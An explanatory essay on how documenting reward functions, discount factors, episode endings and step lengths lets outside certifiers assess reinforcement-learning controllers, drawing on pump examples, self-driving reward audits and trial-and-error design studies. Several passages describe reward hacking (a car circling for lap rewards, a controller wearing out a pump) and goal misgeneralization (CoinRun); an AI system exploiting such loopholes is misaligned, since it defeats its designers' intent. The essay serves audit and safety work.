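# Documenting reward functions and design choices so that outsiders can certify learned control policies

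## What a certifier has to know about a learned controller

A learned control policy is a rule for operating a machine or a piece of software. An optimisation program produces the rule, which an engineer would once have written by hand. The rule takes in what the controller observes, such as a pressure or the distance to the car in front, and returns an action. Often it is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and an engineer who inspects those numbers learns very little about what the controller will do. However, the developers also write a formula that scores behaviour and choose a few settings that determine how far into the future the scores count. An outside certifier, a body independent of the developer that decides whether a system meets stated requirements, can read the formula and settings if the developer has kept a record of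 them.

### How training produces a policy

Designers often produce such a policy with reinforcement learning, a class of methods for making sequences of decisions. They divide time into steps. At each step, the controller observes the state of its surroundings, such as a pump's flow, pressure and bearing temperature, and takes an action, such as setting the motor speed. The surroundings then change, and a reward function returns a number that scores what happened. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting state to an end. As Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, control engineers call the surroundings the plant, and they minimise a cost where others maximise a reward.

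Training aims at a policy whose rewards add up to as much as possible, on average over the chances of the environment. The sum is a weighted one. With r₀ for the reward at the current step, r₁ for the next and so on, the quantity to maximise is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

which the field calls the return. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Murphy gives two reasons for choosing something in between. The sum stays finite even if the task never ends, and quicker success scores higher: at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

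*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) roughly describes many learning algorithms as repeating two steps. They estimate the current policy's return from experience, then use that estimate to choose a better policy. The experience often comes from a simulator. The designers' views on good and bad operation enter this loop only through the return.

### Four choices and one pump

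The reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode, and the length of a time step together determine the return. Knox and colleagues call these four choices the problem specification, and found that published papers on self-driving mostly leave parts of it out. Changing any of the four can change which policy is best.

Suppose that running a pump hard earns a reward of 1 per step for ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, but makes the pump fail at step 30, with a penalty of 20. Running it gently earns no reward and causes no failure. Without discounting, running it gently is better, because running it hard gains 10 and loses 20. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, however, the ten rewards are worth (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9), or about 6.5, and the penalty is only 20 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.8. The best policy is then to run the pump hard, even though it fails. With γ = 0.99, the same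 reward function gives a gain of about 9.6 and a loss of about 14.8, so the best policy is to run the pump gently. The best policy changes near γ = 0.973.

Each step in the table below lasts one minute unless otherwise noted, and the specification is changed in one place at a time. In the last row, the reward per step is a sixth of its original value, so that a minute of hard running still earns 1.

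| Specification | Discounted gain | Discounted loss | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, failure costs 20 | 6.5 | 0.8 | runs the pump hard |
| γ = 0.9, failure costs 200 | 6.5 | 8.5 | runs it gently |
| γ = 0.99, failure costs 20 | 9.6 | 14.8 | runs it gently |
| γ = 0.99, failure costs 20, episode ends at step 25 | 9.6 | 0 | runs it hard |
| γ = 0.99, failure costs 20, ten-second steps | 7.5 | 3.3 | runs it hard |

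In three of the five rows, the controller does not protect the pump, even though the penalty is twice the total reward that hard running can earn. Someone who had only the reward function would reasonably conclude from the size of the penalty that the pump was protected. Under γ = 0.9, the penalty would have to exceed about 154 before the best policy changed.

### Steps, seconds and endings

Engineers often convert γ into a length of time using the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ) steps. The rule comes from treating 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at any given step, so that the average run lasts 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond that point still count, but their weight keeps shrinking. A reward 1/(1 − γ) steps away carries a little over a third of its full weight, and the pump's failure, 30 steps away under γ = 0.9, carries about 4 per cent.

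A certifier can't interpret a horizon given in steps without knowing how long each step lasts. As a rule of thumb, a discount factor γ gives a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second gives a horizon of about two seconds. With steps of an hour, the same γ gives 20 hours. Physical machines run continuously, so someone has to choose the step length, and it is easy to confuse the units of γ. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) states its discount factors per second. For a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds, the paper's γ = 0.5 is about 0.98 per step, which gives a horizon of about a second and a half. A reader who mistook 0.5 for a per-step figure would get 60 milliseconds.

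A developer who changes the step length must also rescale γ to keep the same objective. The formula in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (2023) starts from γ = 0.99 at a step of 16 milliseconds and raises it to the power δt/16, where δt is the new step in milliseconds. A 64-millisecond step therefore needs a γ of about 0.96. The pump with ten-second steps (last row of the table) would have needed about 0.998, but its developers kept γ at 0.99.

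The ways an episode can end need more explanation. Some endings are part of the task, such as a crash or an arrival. Others are timeouts, which a developer adds so that the simulator restarts often and the controller meets varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the way the training code handles a timeout changes what the policy does, even when the reward function stays the same. They built a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, subtracted 1 for every move, and stopped each episode after three steps. When the code treated the timeout as a real ending, the trained policy always headed for the nearest goal, even with too few steps left to reach it. A policy that also received the remaining time as an input stayed still when it could not reach a goal in time. In a third version, the code treated the timeout as an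 interruption and added an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and the policy headed for the more valuable goal.

The same paper reports a more vivid difference in a simulated one-legged hopping robot. One policy was trained to maximise its return over a fixed period, with the remaining time as an input. It learned to make the robot throw itself forward and fall as time ran out, which gained some distance. Another policy, trained on episodes of only 200 steps with timeouts treated as interruptions, kept the robot hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours. A certifier who knew the reward but not how the code treated timeouts could not have predicted which behaviour to expect.

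Researchers disagree about whether settings such as the time limit and discount factor are part of the task or only aids to training. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends treating the time limit as something for the learning system to tune, after experiments in which it substantially affected learning. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes environments in which the discount factor γ is part of the task, because rewards lose value with time or outside events may end the activity at random. Knox and colleagues treat tasks with a natural ending, such as a drive, as undiscounted, and regard the discount as an aid to training.

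For certification, the reason for choosing a value of γ matters much more than the heading it is listed under, since the value shaped the policy either way. A γ of 0.9 may reflect a fact about the pump, such as a one in ten chance at every step that it will be taken out of service for other reasons. Or the developers may have settled on 0.9 because training kept failing at higher values. In experiments by Pardo and colleagues, a standard algorithm often diverged drastically at γ = 1 when the policy had no information about the time remaining.

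### Shaping and hacking

A reward function can contain two kinds of terms. Some measure the outcome that people want. Others reward behaviour that the designer believes will lead to that outcome, because the outcome itself is too rare for the algorithm to learn much from it alone. Adding terms of the second kind is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In Murphy's example, a soccer player that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly and never try to win.

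There is a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays on each move from s to s′ the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When these shaping terms enter the discounted sum, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, the remainder depends only on the starting state. Every policy then gets the same addition, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In the soccer case, the player would lose on moving away from the ball whatever it had gained by touching it. To check this guarantee, a certifier needs the discount factor γ, which appears in the formula, and a separate list of the shaping terms. Knox and colleagues recommend that researchers list these terms separately and report the return both with and without shaping.

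Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward function but defeats the function's purpose. A typical case is a vehicle that circles forever, collecting a reward for progress on each lap, and never reaches its destination. Knox and colleagues prefer to speak of loopholes, because "reward hacking" blames the learner for correctly optimising a flawed formula. The pump under γ = 0.9 is a similar case, except that the loophole is in the horizon rather than the reward function.

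### What reading adds to testing

The specification supplements tests of the finished controller, which cover only the situations someone chose to sample. A 20-minute acceptance test of the pump, repeated a thousand times, would show good flow and no faults, because the failure comes after half an hour. With a few lines of arithmetic on the specification, a certifier could see before any training that it would push the policy towards wearing the pump out, and that a longer test would be better. The specification also shows the direction in which the optimiser was working in situations that no test has covered.

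A documented reward function does not establish that the policy learned to do what the reward favors. Training may stop short of the best policy, so that a pump controller with a sound specification still runs the pump hard. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a less obvious failure, distinct from a flawed specification, in which the specification is correct but the system competently pursues something else once conditions change.

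In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced such cases. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. The reward specified the objective clearly, giving 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters then placed it randomly, the trained policy generally ran past it and continued skilfully to the end of the level. In a maze game, a policy trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result in CoinRun.

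The CoinRun reward was correct, so a certifier who read it would have found no fault. The policy would also have done well in tests on levels like those used in training. The informative fact was the coin's position in the training levels, which a developer can document alongside the reward function. A certifier who knew that position would want to see a test with the coin somewhere else. A record of design choices can therefore help certifiers choose and interpret tests, but it cannot replace testing. How far the record can be trusted as a guide in unfamiliar conditions depends on how much those conditions differ from training, which is often hard to say in advance.

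### Certification, audit and assurance cases

Gaia-X's *Certification*, an entry in the glossary of the European data-infrastructure project, follows the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020 in defining certification as third-party attestation. The companion entry, Gaia-X's *Attestation*, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that specified requirements have been shown to be fulfilled. A developer who issues such a statement about its own product makes a declaration, whereas a certificate comes from a body that is neither supplier nor customer, typically a commercial certification company or a public authority. A certificate does not by itself give a legal guarantee.

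IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association for accreditation, lists processes, systems and persons as well as products among the things that can be certified, and notes that people mostly associate the word with management standards such as ISO 9001. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate for its quality management even if no outsider has examined the discount factor of its pump controller.

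An audit is an examination that may or may not lead to a certificate. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, describe many audits of algorithmic systems as attempts to confirm, internally or externally, that a system conforms to an existing standard or regulation. The developer's own staff (first party), a customer (second party) or an independent firm (third party) can carry out an audit. BSI, the British standards body, points out that the same three parties can carry out conformity assessment in general. Certifiers often base their decisions on an auditor's findings.

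An assurance case is a document that the developer usually writes. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote a widely used definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. In several regulated industries, the authority grants approval only if it finds this argument satisfactory. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, holds that the argument must be indefeasible, which roughly means that no new information would overturn it.

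The international standard for such documents, ISO/IEC 15026-2, requires less. According to BSI's published scope, the case must contain a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but the standard sets no requirements for their quality. Someone still has to judge whether the argument is good, and the problem specification gives that person something specific to assess. If the case for the pump controller assumes that overload damage appears within ten minutes, a short horizon looks defensible, but a pump engineer could quickly identify the assumption as false.

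Certifiers, auditors and readers of an assurance case all depend on what the developer wrote down while building the system. They can ask three questions about any such documentation.

Is the objective recorded? A full answer gives the reward function with its weights, and keeps the shaping terms separate from the outcomes.

To establish the horizon, a certifier needs a record of the discount factor, the step length in seconds, and the rule for ending an episode, including how the training code treats a timeout.

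A certifier needs to know whether the developers recorded the alternatives they rejected and their reasons for rejecting them. Gilbert and colleagues observe that designers must consider a range of feasible specifications before deployment, so there are normally alternatives to record. If the pump's development log shows that the team tried γ = 0.99 and went back to 0.9, the certifier will want to know whether the maintenance schedule justified the return to 0.9 or the team made it because training runs kept crashing.

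## Rewards for self-driving cars, reconstructed by outsiders

Research papers on self-driving cars often describe the reward function, so outsiders can study it without access to the developers' code. Knox and colleagues at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI studied the reward functions in 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, in what is probably the nearest thing to an outside audit of reward functions. They took every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, added some from specialised driving venues, and arbitrarily chose ten to examine closely.

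Only one of the ten papers, on a system named CIRL, stated all four parts of the problem specification. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors, whose replies did not fill every gap. The first author of a paper on highway driving did not know how many seconds a simulator step lasted. The first author of the paper on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, suspected that γ had been 0.99 but was not certain.

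Eight of the ten papers used a γ of 0.99, if the CARLA author's guess is right, but their step lengths varied widely. One on a racing game used steps of 33 milliseconds, and another on lane changes used steps of two seconds. By the 1/(1 − γ) rule, the first horizon is about three seconds and the second is more than three minutes.

### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues devised eight "sanity checks" for examining a reward function independently of the algorithm that will optimise it. Failing any of the first four in the table indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning to look more closely.

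| Check | What counts as a failure | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms reward a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | Written reward, designers' reasons |
| Preference order | A worse trip has a higher return than a better one | Written specification, people's ranking of the trips |
| Indifference point | Driving outscores parking at a crash rate people would not accept | Written specification, an acceptable crash rate |
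| Loopholes | Trained behaviour scores well and defeats the purpose | Written reward and the trained policy's behaviour |
| Missing attributes | No term covers an outcome that people care about | Written reward, list of outcomes |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Written reward |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until the algorithm behaved well | History of the design |
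| Incomplete description | Part of the problem specification is absent | Written specification |

Only the search for loopholes needs a trained policy. An examiner who sees the car behave oddly computes the return of that trip and of the same trip with the odd behaviour removed. If the edited trip scores lower, the reward probably contains a loophole.

It is easier to notice that a reward function is missing an attribute than to define that attribute. A function that rewards progress and ignores the passengers permits violent acceleration, so it needs a term for comfort, but there is no settled way to measure comfort. Progress is also hard to measure. If the term is the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Attributes can also be partly redundant.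 A collision penalty and a term for repair costs both count damage to the car, but the penalty also covers injured pedestrians, and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. The warning about trial and error concerns rewards that designers may have fitted to one algorithm and one set of test conditions.

### Paying for a style of driving

The standard textbooks, by Russell and Norvig and by Sutton and Barto, advise designers to reward outcomes and let the learner work out how to achieve them. In 13 of the 19 papers, Knox and colleagues confidently identified terms that reward a style of driving instead. Some rewarded staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, or keeping far from other vehicles. Others penalised changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. The behaviour these terms encourage usually goes with good driving, but a penalty on lane changes also penalises moving over to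 give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

Two more papers had reward terms that could arguably be either shaping or part of the objective. One rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free, which the law requires in some US states but not others. A certifier therefore can't always tell shaping from the objective by reading the formula, and may have to ask where the car will drive.

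Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted fuel cost would hardly affect collisions, because avoiding a collision is worth so much more than the fuel. This answers an objection that a defender of shaping could raise, that legitimate terms have side effects too, since a fuel cost might discourage accelerating out of danger. Trading one real outcome against another can make the whole trip better. A lane-keeping term has no correct weight in this sense, because nobody wants lane-keeping for its own sake.

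Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping. None separated the shaping terms from the rest of the reward, and none used a form of shaping that comes with a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping. One of these, the racing-game paper, reported that the car missed the best racing line, partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track. Only three of the eight reported the return of their finished policies. When a paper reports frequent collisions and no return, the reader cannot tell whether training ended too early or the reward made the collisions worthwhile.

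### A crash against a parked car

People can easily say which of two trips is better, even when they find it hard to put a number on either. Knox and colleagues therefore tested the rewards on two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They computed each trip's return from the written reward, assuming speeds and route lengths where the papers gave none. They excluded one of the ten rewards because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task. Seven of the other nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

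The table lists the reconstructed returns and the return for a successful trip. The last column, explained in the next part, is the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Km per collision at which driving equals parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 |
| Crossing intersections with a blocked view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
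| CARLA, town driving | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none |
| CIRL, town driving | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | none |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | none |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 | none |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | none |
| Town driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | none |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | none |

When a reward favours driving into a crash over parking, the usual cause is that it rewards progress at every step but penalises a crash only once. The CIRL reward adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h that is 600 a second, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian. The CARLA reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total damage to the car, which the car makes up in a fiftieth of a millimetre. A car that crashes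 also loses the rewards for the rest of the route, so a successful drive scores about twice as much as a crash, but this doesn't make parking the better choice when a crash is certain.

CIRL was also the only paper with a complete specification. It documented the reward well enough for outsiders to find the fault by reading the paper.

The racing game is an exception, because nobody should judge a video game by the safety standards of real roads. One of the other results looks fragile. Knox and colleagues print all their calculations and invite readers to vary the assumptions, expecting the qualitative results to hold. For the reward with a separate motion planner, they assume that the desired speed is always 60 km/h, so a parked car loses about 6,000 points for not driving at that speed. But the policy sets the desired speed itself. If it sets a speed near zero, the same formula gives parking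 a return of about 2,290, which is more than crashing gives, so the reward would pass this test. It would still be a bad reward, because parking would also return more than arriving.

The comparison still takes little effort and is revealing. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls searching for such mismatches the most powerful method he knows of for finding faults in a reward function.

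### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a certain crash below parking and still favour reckless driving, since real trips involve a chance of crashing. The third check measures how large a chance the reward accepts. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and 1 − p the probability that it ends in a crash halfway. Driving and parking score the same when

G(idle) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash),

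where G is the return. The p that solves this equation is the indifference point. If the car succeeds more often than that, driving has the higher expected return.

Few people have a feeling for such a probability, so Knox and colleagues convert it into distance:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route in km.

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-route the car covers before crashing.

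Suppose a 10 km trip scores +10 for success, 0 for idling and −100 for a crash. The equation becomes 0 = 10p − 100(1 − p), so p = 100/110, or about 0.909. That is ten successful trips per crash. Counting the crashed trip as half a trip, the threshold is 10.5 × 10 = 105 km per collision. A commuter who drove 21 km a day at that rate would crash every five days on average, yet the expected reward would be the same as for leaving the car at home. A penalty ten times as large would raise the threshold to 1,005 km.

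Only two of the nine published rewards have a threshold, which is 0.11 km per collision for the intersection reward and 1.02 km per collision for LeTS-Drive. Under the other seven, driving outscores parking even if a crash is certain.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported collisions among US drivers. They also made a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17, roughly 2,000 km per collision, by applying a 37-fold increase in risk. They reasoned that American society forbids drunk driving but allows 16-year-olds to drive, which gives very rough bounds on the risk it tolerates. Under none of the nine rewards would a driver have to be safer than the estimated drunk teenager. Even under LeTS-Drive, the strictest, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager would be acceptable. Police reports miss many minor bumps, but hardly enough to explain so large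 a gap. The 10 km example would need a crash penalty of about 1,995 to match the drunk teenager.

Readers can also check the auditors' work, because the calculations are published. The appendix lists a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which would give a threshold of about 0.2 km. But the reward formula in the same appendix gives a crash return of about −2,342, which yields the published threshold of 1.02 km.

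### Whether a car can learn under a heavy penalty

Developers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties light. An untrained policy crashes often, and if each crash carries a large penalty, standing still may have the highest return of anything the algorithm has tried so far. Training can then get stuck on a policy that never moves the car.

Knox and colleagues accept that this happens and suggest two remedies. Developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or they can begin training with a light collision penalty and raise it as the policy improves, until it reaches the weight people would want on real roads. They justify the second remedy by arguing that the penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it currently drives, whereas the risk society accepts does not. The light penalty is then temporary shaping, and once it is gone, policies are ranked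 by the true reward.

The reply answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and list an experimental demonstration as future work. A certifier assessing such a scheme would need both the final penalty and the schedule by which it increased.

The reward that reaches the algorithm may also differ from the one in the reward function, because some training code clips every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. In the slides, Knox warns about clipping with the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. After clipping to that range, a collision would have only as much weight as an arrival.

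### Whether the discount belongs to the task

All the returns in the table are undiscounted, although nine of the ten papers trained with γ below 1. Knox and colleagues left out the discount because they see it as a training aid. If the discount is instead part of the task, they tested a different objective from the one the developers used.

The choice of γ affects the results. Suppose the 10 km trip takes 10,000 steps and γ is 0.9999. A crash at the halfway point keeps 61 per cent of its weight, while the later arrival keeps only 37 per cent, so the threshold rises from 105 to 170 km. For the published intersection reward, the developers' γ of 0.99 raises the threshold from 0.11 km to about 0.14 km, which is no more acceptable. With CIRL, discounting instead makes the crash matter less. At γ = 0.9 and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the policy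 has almost no incentive to avoid it until it is a second or two away.

One line of research treats discounting as part of what the designer wants. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* separates the objective from the workings of the environment, and describes both tasks that end and tasks that continue by changing only the discount function. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) objects that no one had shown a fixed discount to be suitable for general use, such as modeling human preferences, and derives a different form of discounting from seven axioms of rational choice. On this view, a developer who picks the discount factor γ because training runs smoothly is unknowingly making a decision about values.

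In practice, though, researchers mostly treat the discount factor γ as a training setting rather than part of the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where the learned controller adjusts the settings of a search algorithm, larger discount factors made long-range planning easier but learning less stable. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a separate discount factor to evaluate policies. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that recent work tunes γ like any other training setting, but it also shows that discounting is equivalent to uncertainty about a hazard that may end the run, which supports treating γ as part of the task. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that γ should ideally come from the task, but that in complicated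 tasks a lower value is much more stable even when the objective has no discount.

A developer can record one discount factor for judging behaviour and another for training. The certifier can then compute the thresholds under both and ask for an explanation if the results differ widely.

### From three trips to a score

The ten papers are now at least six years old and describe research prototypes, so the counts are weak evidence about the rewards behind cars on the road today. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) covers driving rewards published as late as 2023. Most of the papers it reviews simply add the terms together, which gives safety no priority over progress, and several leave out passenger comfort. The review classifies the terms without recomputing returns, so it provides no newer count to compare with the seven out of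 nine.

The same review found no method for validating a driving reward except the eight checks. Abouelazm and colleagues consider these hard to apply by hand, and say that driving is so complex that it is impractical to verify manually that a reward does not encourage undesired behaviour. They want an automatic framework and suggest starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations. Their criticism applies mainly to loopholes, since the crash and parking comparisons take only a few lines of arithmetic. Those comparisons, however, cover only three imaginary trips.

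Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the comparison to any number of trips. Their trajectory alignment coefficient compares a person's ranking of trips with the ranking by return. It counts the pairs on which the two rankings agree, P, and the pairs on which they disagree, Q. With X₀ for pairs tied only under the reward and Y₀ for pairs tied only in the person's ranking, the coefficient is

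σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Their driving example gives a return of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It also includes a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, whose expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above parking, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The indifference point, the chance of success at which gambling and parking have equal expected returns, is 50/60, or about 0.83. The gamble's chance of success is higher than that, which also shows that the reward favours it over parking.

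The coefficient needs no "true" reward for comparison, and it scores the reward function and discount factor together. Potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged if the trips in each pair start under the same conditions. A certifier could compute it from the written specification, a set of recorded trips and someone's ranking of them. Partly trained policies are a convenient source of varied trips, but human drivers could also supply them.

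A reward with a high score can still have a dangerous fault. Twelve trips make 66 pairs, and a reward that got only the gamble wrong would score 0.97. Certifiers should therefore ask for the list of disagreements as well as the coefficient.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game about food and water. They picked the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time when they had only the reward functions, and 93 per cent of the time when they also had the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance measure, so the study avoided the difficulty of getting a good ranking from a person, and its timings exclude the work of producing one.

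A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match a human judge's preferences. All could see the returns of the trips they were comparing, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were tiny and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Tuning was slow even with the coefficient, taking 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 without it.

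Muslimani and colleagues therefore wrote a program that learns the weights from human preferences by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. They tested it in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. Given preferences for aggressive driving, it learned a collision penalty near zero, compared with the default of 0.5. Given preferences for timid driving, it learned a penalty of 2.4 and no reward for overtaking. As anyone who read the two sets of weights could have predicted, the aggressive policies had significantly more collisions than the timid ones.

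In two simpler simulated tasks, the learned reward was a neural network whose weights a reader could not interpret. A certifier can still run chosen trips through such a network and compare the returns. Knox and colleagues expect their checks to evaluate learned rewards at least partially.

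## Reward functions that were tried and dropped

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their self-driving rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained a policy on it and watched the result. Then they adjusted the weights or replaced terms and retrained until the policy drove satisfactorily. The formula such a team publishes is the last in a series, and readers can't tell from it how many came before or what was wrong with them.

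Designers stop tuning the reward when one algorithm, trained for a certain time in one simulator, behaves well. The reward may suit only that combination, a problem known as overfitting. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than they trained the candidates. With the extra training, a policy may find a loophole that it had not reached when the designers were watching, and a reader could not tell this from the reward formula.

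Trial and error also removes faults. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the reward functions from the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had noticed policies exploiting any and adjusted the rewards. If so, the worst driving these teams saw came from rewards they discarded, and a certifier would want to know about those rewards.

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of trial and error. Designers may tune shaping terms that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward when they learn from a policy's behaviour something about what they want. If a team halves its collision penalty, it may have done so because it learned that the simulator was counting a harmless brush with the kerb as a collision, or because the car would not move under the heavier penalty. The resulting formula is the same in both cases, but a certifier would have many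 more questions about the second.

### Thirty designers and a small grid

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, of whom 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. In the same survey, 89 per cent considered their own rewards less than optimal, according to *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023).

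Booth and colleagues studied how trial and error affects a reward function, using the grid game about food and water that Muslimani and colleagues later borrowed. Food lies in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the player is not hungry. The player can eat only when not thirsty, and thirst has a one in ten chance of returning at each step. A reward function in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, would match the score exactly.

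Booth and colleagues trained a simple learning algorithm on 5,196 such rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the score achieved during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones a correlation near 0. The correlation was 0.07 when they changed γ from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience alters what the algorithm has learned. A reward's rank under one setting therefore barely predicted its rank under the other. One reward kept the player fed for about 47 of the 200 steps at γ = 0.8, but for only about 6 at γ = 0.99.

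Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on 107 rewards that people had written. In the first ten runs, one of these gave about 46 fed steps per episode with the DDQN algorithm and almost none with A2C. In 30 fresh runs, the figures were about 28 and 3. The difference was real, but the first ten runs had exaggerated it, as tends to happen when someone picks the most extreme of many noisy results. A developer who compares candidates on one or two runs each will sometimes drop the better one by chance.

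In the main experiment, 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Booth and colleagues kept them all and later trained standard versions of three algorithms (DDQN, A2C and PPO) on each one.

The test for overfitting covered the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easiest layout. For 15 of them, or 68 per cent, a dropped reward beat the submitted one under at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that kept the player fed for about 28 steps an episode under DDQN, and submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2. The criterion is lenient, since a lead of four steps per episode under one algorithm out of three was enough. The test did not use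 the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it shows that the choice of reward often depended on the set-up, but not that participants chose badly for the set-up they had. A certifier could run the same test on a commercial controller, but only if the developer had kept the dropped rewards.

More worryingly, 16 of the experiment's 30 participants (53 per cent) submitted a reward whose best policy fails at the task in at least one layout. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy directly, so poor training cannot explain the failures. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards were correct, compared with 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. One participant assigned −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward never eats, because standing at the water and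 drinking forever earns 0.3 per step, whereas a trip to the food risks a walk back at −1 per step.

This participant had explained the numbers aloud by ranking the four states from best to worst. Most participants (83 per cent) reasoned this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. A certifier who found such an explanation in a development log would know to compute the return of a whole episode first.

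A log could also have revealed a confound in the experiment. The game moved the food and water every time a participant trained a new policy, so two rewards might have been tested on layouts of very different difficulty. On the smaller of the two grids, the food could be three steps from the water or nine. A participant could easily have credited a new reward with an improvement that came from an easier layout.

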